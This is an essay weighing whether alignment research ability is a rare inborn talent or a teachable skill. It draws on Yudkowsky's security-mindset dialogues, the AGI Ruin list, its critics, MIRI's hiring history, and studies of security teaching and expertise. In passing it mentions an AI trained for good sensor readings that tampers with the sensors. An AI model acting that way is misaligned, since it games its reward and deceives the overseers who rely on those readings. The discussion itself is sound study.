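# Is skill at alignment research a rare talent or can it be taught?

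## What is in dispute, and the 2017 essays on security mindset

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It ranges from abstract theory to experiments on current models, and the two extremes require rather different people.

Theorists reason about AI systems in general, including systems more capable than any that exist. A theorist might try to define what it means for an AI agent to accept correction from its operators, then try to prove that some design has that property or find a counterexample. Often the only check on this work is other people's scrutiny of the argument, which can go on for years. Experimenters work with models they can train and examine. They might train a language model on flawed data and measure how far its misbehaviour spreads, or trace which internal computations produce a given answer. They may discover within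 days that a belief is wrong, though a result that holds for today's models can fail for the next ones. This difference matters here because people generally improve faster at a skill when they soon learn whether they were right.

People enter alignment research by several routes. Some take a doctorate in machine learning, and others come from software engineering, mathematics or physics. Many start with an online course or a reading group, then apply for a grant or a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks. The field has no licensing exam, so the people who allocate mentors, money and jobs have to judge who is fit for the work, and they disagree about what makes someone fit.

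Four claims are often treated as one in that disagreement: that the decisive ability is inborn, that it is rare, that no known method teaches it, and that a good judge can recognise it early. Any one of them can be true without the others. Nearly every child is born able to acquire a language, so an inborn ability need not be rare. Few people can read cuneiform, mainly because few study it. The lack of a known teaching method reflects what teachers can do now, and would change if somebody found one. An ability could also be inborn and rare but show itself only after ten years of work.

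The practical advice depends on which claim one accepts. A funder who thinks the ability is rare and shows early will run talent searches, while one who thinks it is rare but doesn't show until late has reason to make many small grants and wait. If the only problem is that nobody has worked out how to teach it, funders should pay for research into teaching it.

### The password example

Much of the argument borrows from computer security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier helped popularize the phrase "security mindset", and illustrated it in *The Security Mindset* (2008) with a toy ant farm. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote the address where the company should send them. A friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

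Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the phrase in two fictional dialogues in November 2017, five years before his remarks on geniuses. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its work on alignment theory. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a philanthropist named Amber questions a security professional named Coral, who mostly expresses Yudkowsky's own views.

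Coral begins by explaining why security is harder than ordinary debugging. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs, even at a billion a second, would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may find one directly. Yudkowsky thinks any process that searches hard for particular outcomes, malicious or not, can push a system into states its builders never pictured, and he expects advanced AI to involve such searches.

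He then splits security mindset in two. The easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. The harder half, deep security, is redesigning a system so that its safety depends on fewer assumptions. His main example is a computer that checks passwords.

The obvious design stores usernames and passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file and moves it to a protected part of the disk. The passwords are then safe only if nobody can read that part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else, so that the thief must steal two things. Coral answers that the computer has to decrypt the file to check it, so the key must also be on the machine, and whatever trick exposes one hiding place will probably expose the other.

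Adding more keys helps less than it seems to, because one bug that lets a thief read the raw disk gives him all seven. The chance of losing everything therefore stays close to the chance of that one bug. If he instead had a separate, independent one-in-a-hundred chance of finding each key, he would get all seven once in 10¹⁴ tries. Each new hiding place also needs new code, which may contain the bug.

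Coral's own solution is a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone can tell, infeasible to reverse. The computer stores only the hash of each password, and when a user types a password, it hashes the input and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the entire file can't log in with the stolen hashes, because the computer would hash them again and the results wouldn't match. Coral's first line of defence therefore doesn't depend on keeping the file secret. She would still protect the file in case the hash function has an unknown flaw, and would mix random data into each password before hashing it in case some users choose weak ones.

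A designer can think of hiding the password file or encrypting it by imagining a thief. To arrive at hashing, she has to examine her own reasoning, find the belief that the system's security depends on, and ask whether she can do without it. Yudkowsky therefore suspects that hashing takes a separate skill. In his dialogue, Amber isn't persuaded and sees hashing as a cleverer idea of the same sort. Coral concedes that real categories are often fuzzy, but holds that deep ideas are rarer and that fewer people come up with them.

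The password hashing example has a weakness that Amber doesn't raise, which is that a programmer who uses hashing today has shown only that she read the textbook. Yudkowsky's claim has to be about people who think of such a technique before any textbook teaches it. He does say that ordinary paranoids should learn the standard deep ideas and call in a professional for the rest.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is a field without a textbook. He recalls discussing how to measure how fast a growing AI system improves, so that it would not get far overnight with no human watching. The other person thought such fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. If the system pauses after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, the design no longer depends on whether that improvement takes a month or a millisecond.

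### What Yudkowsky says about talent

Amber asks whether these abilities are innate and untrainable. Coral's answer is more hedged than some readers thought. She says it has sometimes seemed to her that there is "a kind of qualitative step or gear" even in ordinary paranoia, where some people can take the view of someone who wants their code to break and others cannot. She describes an amateur who invents a weak cipher. When asked what could go wrong with it, he worries that the encryption is so strong that the data would be unrecoverable if the password were lost.

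But she also offers explanations that have little to do with missing talent. Such people may have an instinctive "political off-switch", or be afraid to let go of their mental anchors. She adds that talent "vastly benefits from training and practice". She is more pessimistic about deep security, where she guesses that many people will prove unable to think in the required way, and the dialogue ends by mentioning "some fairly mysterious innate talents" that a learner would already need. Of the four claims, then, Yudkowsky confidently asserts that the talent is rare but mostly just suspects that it is innate.

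He also worries that some readers who are capable of the skill will be too anxious or underconfident to try developing it, for fear of only imagining that they have it. He thinks anyone who can feel the difference between a deep idea and a shallow one should at least try now and then to produce a deep one. He argues that holding back does no good, because the overconfident will press on regardless. When Amber fails at an exercise and says she isn't good enough, Coral replies "Not yet, anyway" and tells her not to draw a conclusion from one failure.

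The exercise is the closest MIRI's dialogue comes to a method for teaching deep security. The learner writes down the story of why a system is safe, then rewrites it until it contains only neutral facts, with no mention of what anybody wants. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify, because it is only a claim that the attacker fails. Coral wants two statements instead: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as one picked at random from 2⁵⁰ possibilities), and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. With those figures, an attacker has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing a given password.

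Coral then supports the limit of a trillion tries with three smaller assumptions: the system rejects attempts less than one second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and there are fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. Together these allow about 780 billion tries, which is under the limit, and the learner can now ask whether she believes each assumption. Coral calls the exercise a "screwy piece of advice" that probably won't work, and when Amber asks whether it trains deep security, Coral says she is "wildly guessing".

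### Hiring, and the odds of success

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, sees no need to think about security yet. Amber protests that he is clearly bright. Coral replies that security mindset seems to be a separate talent from the g factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests estimate. If the two went together, she says, the internet would be far more secure.

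That is thin evidence, because capable people would probably also produce insecure software if their employers had little reason to pay for security. Coral partly admits this later when she says that shipping with undiscovered holes is "not even the wrong decision" for products that hold nothing valuable and can't hurt anyone.

Amber's next idea is to hire an adviser. Yudkowsky responds with an idea from the investor and essayist Paul Graham, which he calls the Design Paradox. People with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but the heads of most big companies lack it, so they can't tell a talented designer from somebody who is good at looking like one. Coral fears that investors will likewise hire whichever security adviser talks most gravely about risk. Funders of alignment research who lack the skill may also be unable to recognise it in others, even if experts can spot it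 early.

The paradox may be weaker than it sounds, since judging a skill could take less expertise than practicing it. One commenter under the dialogue described a medical equipment company that made an in-house developer its head of security. The developer hired consultants, took training and went to hacker conferences, and after some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit real specialists. Coral doesn't consider this way out of the paradox, though the evidence for it here is a single anecdote.

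Amber then asks whether a little advice might raise the drone project's chances from 0% to 10%. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000:1. Good advice, tactfully given, might make him five times likelier to succeed, at 200,000:1, which raises his chance from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to about 47%. Plotted against the logarithm of the odds, probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so multiplying the odds noticeably changes the probability only in the middle.

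The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show what odds anyone actually starts from. Yudkowsky made up the million to one, and a reader who starts Mr. Topaz at ten to one against would conclude that advice is well worth giving. One critic asked whether Coral could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. The critic also pointed to PayPal, whose success owed much to fighting fraud, although its founders did not at first expect fraud to be a problem.

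### Objections, and evidence on teaching the mindset

That critic had earlier replied to the first dialogue, having recently taken a university class in computer security. He reported that the exam scores in the class had one peak, whereas an ability that people either have or lack might have produced two. He also thought Coral was too quick to dismiss security principles as platitudes. His class had taught a list of them, such as giving each part of a system only the privileges it needs and denying access by default, and a student could collect examples of each and practise applying them. He had also found that people can improve dramatically at finding bugs by reading code. To explain why so much software is insecure, he said that he had worked at companies that skipped even basic checks, and that nobody in the industry gets promoted for preventing an attack.

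The single peak doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because two distinct groups can easily produce one. If half a class has a talent and half lacks it, and each half's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the combined curve has two peaks only when the averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Men and women differ plainly in average height, yet their combined heights form something close to a single peak. A rare talent would be even harder to see. If one student in fifty were gifted, a class of a hundred would have two, too few to form a peak. The exam also covered known flaws and principles, which a student can master without being able to invent the next one. The scores do count against the cruder belief that students divide into large camps of those who can do security and those who can't. Two peaks would not have proved innateness either, since earlier experience could produce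 them.

His other objection concerns Yudkowsky's use of a quotation. Yudkowsky cites Schneier's opinion that it is "far easier to teach someone domain expertise" than a security mindset, but leaves out the context. Schneier offered this as speculation while introducing a course he admired, in which Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington was trying to teach that mindset. Kohno's students posted security reviews of everyday things. One student, who had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, worked out how a thief might do the same. Schneier wrote that there was "nothing magical" about the class and that anyone could practise by taking an attacker's point of view. He considered the mindset hard to teach, but did not say it couldn't be taught. Yudkowsky does credit classes of this kind, but only with training ordinary paranoia.

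Kohno continued this work in a 2010 handout with Johnson, *Science Fiction Prototyping, the Broader Content, and Computer Security*, which called thinking about the adversary perhaps the most important skill in the course and had students explore it through science fiction. The idea has also spread to Carleton College, where *Practicing your security mindset* gives students credit for posting observations in Schneier's manner, one before the midterm break and one after.

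It is harder to establish whether such assignments change how anyone thinks. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, complain that research on security teaching mostly counts students' errors or tests their recall of simple facts. They watched 15 undergraduates think aloud for an hour while securing a text adventure game that let players save their progress as a passcode. Only two of the students had taken a security-related course, but 13 showed at least part of a security mindset, though often not all of it.

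Those students' solutions fit Yudkowsky's division fairly well. Eleven disguised the passcode with simple ciphers or tables of odd-looking strings, which amounts to hiding the file. A few had the game reject any passcode that broke the game's rules. One saw almost at once that a player on the third level could have at most four health upgrades, so a code for six had to be false. That check works even if a cheat can read the passcode, although a forged code that follows the rules would still get through. The prompt had warned everyone that players would cheat, so we can't tell from the sessions who would have thought of cheating unprompted, which is the test Coral applies to Mr. Topaz.

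The differences look wider without a prompt. Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 computer science students for *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, and did not mention security in the recruitment advertisement. Half the students had taken a security course. Some had firm and detailed views of attackers. Others formed their opinions as they talked, and two, neither of whom had taken a security course, could not name one word they associated with computer security. Training might explain the gap, but so might interest, since students who care about security are more likely to take the course.

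*Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, 2015) is the closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's two halves. In a class of 75 at New York University, each student wrote a program to control who could read or change a file, and then wrote attacks on everyone else's. The researchers ran 325 attacks against 61 working defences. The best attacker broke 92% of the defences and the weakest 23%. Students who defended well also attacked well, but many good attackers had written poor defences. Many defences failed because the students who wrote them had assumed, without noticing, that only one file would be open at a time. The researchers concluded that secure coding requires the ability to recognise and reflect on one's assumptions, as well as the ability to make things fail.

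This finding, which came from grading students' homework, is very close to Yudkowsky's distinction and supports his view that attacking is easier than defending. But it can be explained without assuming that defence takes a different kind of mind, because an attacker needs to find only one hole and a defender has to close them all. The researchers also didn't follow the students to see whether the weak defenders improved.

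Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 security professionals and found that the mindset involves three connected activities: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating whether they matter. These "develop in different ways", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single ability that a person has or lacks. But all 21 already identified strongly as having the mindset, so the interviews can't show how many others tried to acquire it and failed.

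## The case that the decisive ability is rare

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong, a forum he founded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Most of the list's 43 points give reasons he expects AGI to kill everyone. Points 38 to 41 are about the people trying to prevent that, and in them he hedges much less than he did in his 2017 dialogues.

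In point 38 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thinks the field couldn't recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. In point 39 he says he came to see the dangers himself, without anyone arguing him into it. He calls this ability an "opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and guesses that it has something to do with security mindset, but says he doesn't know how to train it into others. He says he tried very hard to find or train a replacement for himself before his health declined, and failed. That is one teacher's experience, and he doesn't claim that no method could work.

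In point 40, Yudkowsky rejects a popular proposal to pay the world's most brilliant mathematicians and scientists to switch to alignment, for three reasons. Such people proved themselves in fields where people soon learn whether a result is right, and they may do worse without that feedback. They chose fields that made their genius easy to see, which may not have been where the world most needed it. And the ability he has in mind is so rare that any given genius probably lacks it.

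The last reason is true but doesn't help much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in 100,000 has the ability and one top mathematician in 100 does. Nearly all top mathematicians would lack it, but each would still be a thousand times more likely to have it than a random adult. A recruiter needs to know how strongly the ability goes with mathematical talent, and Yudkowsky gives no estimate. He concedes that "real high-powered talents" have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, truly interested and well read.

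He would have more hope, though not much, if funders separated promising large sums to anyone who produces good work from paying people in advance because they might produce it later. Funders could make the promise without predicting who has talent, but someone would still have to judge the finished work, which he has just said the field can't do.

Some of this depends on how much feedback alignment research can get. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts that many projects miss the key difficulties and that people drift towards whatever is tractable. But he expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before the stakes become extreme. He also thinks that checking an idea is much easier than producing it in nearly every field, though he was discussing how to check proposals from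 AI systems. If he is right, proven geniuses would be working in conditions more like those they are used to, and a funder wouldn't need Yudkowsky's talent to recognise it in someone else.

### Could anybody else have written the list?

In point 41 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that a core alignment researcher needs the ability "to spontaneously write it from scratch", not just to read it and agree. Since nobody else had published such a list, he concludes that he is the only person who can. He allows that others may have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up, though he doubts it.

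Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, called this "ridiculously unfair" in the comments under Yudkowsky's list. He spent about an hour matching its points to earlier publications and concluded that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in it. He then picked three points at random to check his matches. Another commenter mostly accepted two of them but rejected the third. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI that imitates human writing well enough must be doing dangerous thinking of its own, whereas Hubinger's passage was about whether imitation could compete with other training methods.

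Christiano made a similar objection. He said that ARC's report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows contained at least ten difficulties that were as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half of those ten were also on the list. One is that an AI trained to produce good sensor readings could tamper with the sensors. Christiano thought the choice of points reflected Yudkowsky's interests more than any objective ranking of importance.

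Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he was asking for people who discover new difficulties unprompted, and that matching known difficulties to citations doesn't show that ability. Yudkowsky challenged Hubinger to name difficulties missing from the list, preferably ones Yudkowsky hadn't come up with himself. Hubinger gave five off the top of his head, and Yudkowsky replied that he had been trying to list more central ones. Someone else pointed out that people disagree about which difficulties are central.

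A capable person might also have chosen not to write such a list. In another thread under Yudkowsky's list, a commenter split the job into having the idea, deciding to try, not giving up and being capable, and doubted that capability was what stopped most people. A researcher there said he could have produced a similar list early that year, but it would have taken him a month, which he preferred to spend on his own research. He admitted that he would not have thought of AI risk without someone pointing it out, and point 39 is about the ability to see the problem unprompted. Yudkowsky replied that other people have more stamina than he does, and that if the knowledge were widespread, somebody should have made at least a badly written attempt.

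The best defence in that thread is that the silence is evidence of how common the ability is. It may be an unfair test of any individual, particularly one who read Yudkowsky before having a chance to think of the ideas alone, but a world full of people with this ability would probably have produced more such lists.

That is correct, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty other people were capable of writing such a list and each had a 5% chance of doing so before 2022. The chance that none of them did would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, compared with 100% if nobody else was capable. The absence of another list would then favour Yudkowsky's view by a little under three to one. If each person's chance were 1%, it would favour his view by only about 1.2 to one.

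Using the list as a test also assumes that its points are right, and people still argue about that. Point 8 is the claim that methods for solving the problems we want an AI to solve will readily solve ones we'd rather it didn't. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the pseudonymous lc (2026) argues that this turned out wrong where it mattered, because AI companies spend billions on training particular skills and those skills improve much faster than the rest. A critic replied that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. If the field can't settle this after four years of watching real models, Yudkowsky has a point about its ability to recognise progress, but his list is a poor test.

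### Whom MIRI tried to hire

MIRI's recruiters have described the people they want in very different ways. Luke Muehlhauser was head of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, when the career advice charity 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *High impact interview 1*. He said his most important hires would be people with extremely high mathematical ability, such as gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His ideal team was Yudkowsky plus "9 young John Conways", after the British mathematician. He named funding as the main obstacle, and added that nine such people might not exist. He thought the whole team might cost as little as $5 million a year. In point 40, Yudkowsky gives $5 million per genius as an example of spending that wouldn't buy great alignment work.

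The requirements in later notices were less unusual. MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) advertised for someone to build programs that prove theorems about systems like themselves. Applicants needed experience with functional programming, which a person can learn from a textbook, preferably in languages such as Coq or Lean that can check proofs.

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI set the bar at the level of a "high-end Google programmer" and told readers that they didn't need "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". They also didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience, but they did have to think naturally in mathematics or code and take the problem seriously. That excludes most people, but many thousands of programmers would qualify.

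This doesn't quite contradict point 40, because the jobs were different. Muehlhauser wanted people to solve basic problems in decision theory and mathematics. By 2018 MIRI was doing more programming, and it noted that a researcher can find out whether code passes its checks. Yudkowsky was writing in 2022 about people who could find the important problems. An organisation may need only a few such people and still have work for many others.

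MIRI's slow growth is weak evidence of scarcity. It wanted ten new researchers in 2018 and 2019, and reported partway through that period that it had added two. But it had decided to keep most of its new research private, and expected this to make newcomers harder to attract and evaluate.

### Terence Tao and the hardest problems

Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is the usual example in arguments about recruiting geniuses. In April 2025, someone asked on LessWrong whether a person with his gifts could be taught what Yudkowsky thinks such people may lack. They were asking only about cases where alignment is so hard that it probably needs a new way of building AI.

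The questioner divided intelligence into two kinds. "IQ" covered the size of working memory, the speed and accuracy of thinking, pattern recognition and precise recall. "Consistency of world model" meant building deep theories over years while noticing even tiny contradictions. Roughly, people with the first kind have many ideas, while people with the second can tell which ideas are good. The questioner gave Tao and John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and modern computing, as examples of the first kind, and Einstein, and perhaps Yudkowsky, as examples of the second.

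The questioner then asked whether a trustworthy and motivated Tao, aged 20, would make far more progress than everyone so far if he studied the field carefully with Yudkowsky among his mentors. The questioner suspected that much of the second ability can be trained, especially in people with very high IQs, but didn't know how far away good techniques were. A trained habit of checking might replace a natural one, so that a person would perform at the level of whichever was stronger. In that case, von Neumann might overtake Einstein with the right training.

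If this guess is right, a teaching method could work and still look useless. Say a student has a natural ability of 7 on some scale and a course gives her a trained skill of 5. She will still perform at 7 until her trained skill exceeds it. But nobody has measured the second ability, and the questioner offered no data. One reply suggested that it might depend more on personality, or that people might acquire it from their culture.

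People who argue about hiring Tao also disagree about who could judge him. One thought alignment researchers could tell after a trial whether his early ideas were promising, much as English professors could judge his writing. Another found it laughable that a field that has never aligned a general AI might decide he was not a good fit.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) worked on the hard problems of alignment for about a decade, partly at MIRI. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he tells people considering the same work, "You may not be cut out for this research. That's ok." He first warns them that such problems attract less funding, mentorship and recognition, so the remark is about what people are willing to give up as well as what they can do. He would rather they openly turn the work down than take an easier job and persuade themselves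 that it is the same thing.

He also advises beginners to invent complete proposals for safe AI, and find out why they fail, five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He has suggested to about ten people that they take an ordinary job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He isn't sure this has worked for anyone, though he and another MIRI researcher may have started in roughly that way. His best guess at a real test is to pay newcomers for one to four years of independent investigation. A test that long could detect an ability that appears late, but testing 200 people would take 200 to 800 years of salaried work.

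Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done, and therefore that "human intelligence amplification is a better investment". If nobody alive is able enough, neither a talent search nor a course will solve the problem, and the only option left is to make people more able. A method that worked on embryos would take about twenty years to produce a researcher, so somebody would have to hold AI back in the meantime. Benson-Tilsen also thinks stopping AGI research is more important than working on alignment.

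### When searching beats teaching

Whether a funder should search for talent or teach it depends heavily on how much better the best person is than the rest. In an invented group of 200 people, 199 produce one unit of useful research each, and the other is an outlier who will produce nothing unless somebody finds and supports her. A training programme that raised the 199 people's output by half would add 99.5 units, so a search would add more only if the outlier could produce more than that.

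If the outlier is worth 1,000 units, the search is worth about ten times as much as the training, and even a search with a one-in-ten chance of finding her would roughly match the training. The two are equal if she is worth 99.5 units. If she is worth 3, the training is worth about 33 times as much as the search.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the outlier already works in the field and the training helps her too, the training adds another 500 units and a search adds nothing. A strict filter can also do harm, because the field loses the full 1,000 units if the filter mistakenly rejects her.

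The sum also assumes that small contributions add up. Yudkowsky would probably say that they don't for the problems he cares about, just as a hundred people who can each jump one metre can't together jump a ten-metre gap. Training would then matter only if it made someone able to solve such a problem. The assumption seems more reasonable for experiments on current models, because one team can use another's data and tools. Forum commenters have suggested that the best mathematicians may be more than a thousand times as productive as average ones, but nobody has measured the ratio for alignment.

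### Research on talent and practice

Psychologists have evidence from other fields on how much ability matters near the top. Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins in 1971. He and his colleagues gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a test for university applicants several years older, because the brightest children all score near the maximum on tests for their own age and a harder test can separate them.

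*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) followed 1,975 people from the top 1% of ability for about twenty years. Even in this group, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have earned a doctorate, a patent or tenure at a leading American university. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared 1,586 such people with others who held the same level of degree. The higher scorers were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) tracked 320 people from the top one in 10,000. By the age of 38, 44% had a doctorate, against about 2% of American adults.

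These results count against the idea that ability stops mattering once a person is bright enough. They don't show that the ability is inborn, since a score at 13 also reflects home and school, and high scorers often took accelerated courses afterwards. The results fit Muehlhauser's search for Olympiad medallists better than they fit Yudkowsky's point 40. The researchers picked out promising children with an ordinary test and counted their later patents and publications, the easily visible successes that Yudkowsky distrusts. They didn't measure who notices a problem that everyone else has missed.

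*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The share of variation in performance associated with differences in practice was 26% for games, 21% for music, 18% for sports, 4% for education and less than 1% for professions. The share was also higher for more predictable activities, at 24% for the most predictable, such as running, and 4% for the least predictable, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

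Alignment theory is surely nearer to the aircraft emergency, so these figures look bad for teaching. But Ericsson and Harwell (2019) objected, in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice on the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, that many of the studies counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. When they included only practice with individual goals and feedback, usually under a teacher, the share rose to 29%, and to 61% after they corrected for measurement error. That correction is large and depends on how unreliable one thinks the original measurements were.

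Even the lower figures don't measure how much a good course could achieve, because they describe only the practice that people happened to do. In a country without schools, differences in schooling explain none of the differences in literacy, yet a school would still teach children to read. The rest of the variation isn't all talent either, since it includes luck, starting age and errors in the data. Alignment theorists don't agree on a measure of good work, which a similar study of them would need.

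## The case that skill can be learned, and the criticism of ranking people by intelligence

Because alignment theorists don't agree on what counts as good work, newcomers depend heavily on senior people's opinions of their ability. In November 2022 a student who was leaving Stanford to work on alignment complained about this on LessWrong, in *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. An earlier post had suggested that some alignment researchers should try to slow AI development instead. The student took that post to mean that everyone is an "X% researcher" who should stay only if X is above some threshold. A commenter replied that the earlier post made no such blanket recommendation.

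The student answered that people improve. Someone who has done alignment research for a year almost certainly has untried ways to get better, so nobody should be very confident about how good they will become. The student also suspected that people burn out partly because those around them keep hinting that they aren't good enough and never will be.

One reader pointed out that an unpleasant verdict can still be correct, and that the post gave little reason to think people improve as much as it claimed. The student accepted the criticism but added, also as an opinion, that most people could improve far more than they expect because few of them try very hard. The thread has somewhat better support for the narrower claim that a year is too short to judge someone. One participant had heard from various researchers that evaluating someone's output takes one to two years. The same participant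 reported that John Wentworth, who has tried to train alignment researchers, thinks people have to get through about five years of bad ideas before they reach possibly good ones. If Wentworth is right, a one-year trial would reject nearly everyone, including those who would later do well, and a fair trial would take years of work.

Another commenter in the thread suggested thinking of talent as a rate of learning. They estimated that an hour of practice improved their drawing ten times as much as their basketball. On this view, everyone can learn, but some people need more hours. If every hour counted equally, a person who learned half as fast as a colleague but put in three times the hours would end up 50% better. The commenter thought enjoyment mattered most, since it largely determines how many hours people put in. But they warned that original research often gives poor feedback, and that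 some people struggle for so long that they should choose another career.

### A verdict from 2015, and a researcher who quit

Another commenter was told in 2015 that they were probably not smart enough to work on alignment. A senior person said this at the commenter's first workshop with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, because the commenter had avoided mathematics in high school and had never entered a contest. By then the commenter had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months, or roughly 400 hours. Other senior people encouraged them to continue, and in 2017 the person who had discouraged them admitted the mistake.

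The story shows that a respected judge can be wrong, but not how often. People who believed a similar verdict and left the field probably weren't reading the thread. The commenter also said they hadn't done much impressive alignment research yet, so the retraction may have been premature too. The judge had relied on legible talent, meaning ability that outsiders can verify. Yudkowsky distrusts it as a guide to who can do alignment research. The commenter agreed with the student about improvement but thought misjudged aptitude was the bigger problem, since a bad job or a miserable doctorate can make a capable person look incompetent. They recommended giving more people trial tasks.

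A former alignment researcher took the opposite lesson from their career. They had fallen below the threshold, regretted not giving up sooner, and were happier in a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. They wished the field's guides had told people below a certain level not to try, though they weren't sure they would have listened.

Both could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people are considering the field and 50 of them would do well. If blunt discouragement puts off 40% of each group, the field loses 20 good researchers and 380 others avoid a serious mistake. Discouragement does more good if it mainly deters people who would fail, and more harm if it mainly deters the self-critical, as Yudkowsky feared in 2017 when he wrote that the overconfident will press on regardless. Another commenter worried more about people who force themselves into the field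 out of obligation than about weak researchers who love the work, since those researchers may improve and are at least enjoying themselves.

One defender of the threshold compared alignment with medicine, where students who do badly in organic chemistry or on the entrance exam don't become doctors. But medical schools can check whether their filter works. Skeptic magazine reports a correlation of more than 0.6 between entrance exam scores and scores on licensing exams during medical school. Alignment has no licensing exam to check a filter against. Another person agreed that filters matter, but had never heard people in any other community say "you might not be smart enough" so openly, and guessed that too many people were ruling themselves out.

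The defender also said that poor alignment work can easily do more harm than good, but didn't explain how. A company might, for example, release a dangerous system because it passed a flawed safety test. Beginners working through known problems at home can't do that kind of damage, so the risk is more a reason to check work before anyone relies on it than a reason to stop people from learning. In a later discussion about hiring, another commenter thought it was hard for research to do net harm unless it spread dangerous information or wasted a mentor's time.

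### Arguments that the bar is low

Several forum posts argue, for different reasons, that people overestimate how good they need to be to do alignment research. One alignment researcher wrote that the field had somewhere between 70 and 300 people at the time, that most of them were doing work unlikely to be of much use, and that they were confused about many things. The researcher came from game programming, had only a bachelor's degree and was bad at mathematics, yet had written about ten posts that seemed helpful. The researcher advised starting from the problem, working backwards to what a solution would need, and learning things only as they become necessary.

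A small and confused field may be easy to enter, but it may also be confused because its problems are hard. The researcher was also judging their own posts. Getting hired, at least, has since become hard. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations were extremely selective because they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, and that AI automation was increasing what a human has to contribute.

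Another writer argued that nobody needs to be a genius because science advances through many small steps. They gave the example of atomic theory, where Niels Bohr and others built on the work of seven lesser-known figures, including Charles Janet, Edmund Stoner and John Nicholson. Each of the seven had published one or two ideas that helped others make progress, though some of the ideas were wrong.

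If alignment works like this, Yudkowsky's drone example is misleading, because it includes only one adviser's help. Nine improvements that each multiplied the odds by five would turn odds of a million to one against into about two to one in favour. This holds only if small contributions accumulate, which Yudkowsky would probably deny.

The history of atomic theory is also weaker support than it seems. Being little known today doesn't mean those seven men had ordinary ability, and the list leaves out everyone whose wrong ideas led nowhere. Physicists could use experiments to sort good ideas about the atom from bad ones, which alignment theorists often can't do. When a reader asked for examples of valuable AI safety research by people far from genius, the writer declined to give any because the choice would be subjective.

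A different post listed traits that can partly make up for lower intelligence, such as humility, a real understanding of other people's views and a commitment to keep learning. Its writer accepted that some minimum level of intelligence is needed, but thought most people in effective altruism already had it. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Much of the post was about being a good member of the community, such as by giving feedback and emotional support. A commenter noted that the bar for contributing may be low even though the bar for getting paid is high. Yudkowsky's claim was about a much smaller group, so none of this contradicts it.

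### Complaints about ranking people by IQ

Critics of the emphasis on IQ argue that IQ predicts research ability poorly, that talking about it deters capable people, and that the emphasis makes the distribution of status unfair. Each claim needs its own evidence, since even a perfectly accurate test could deter capable people.

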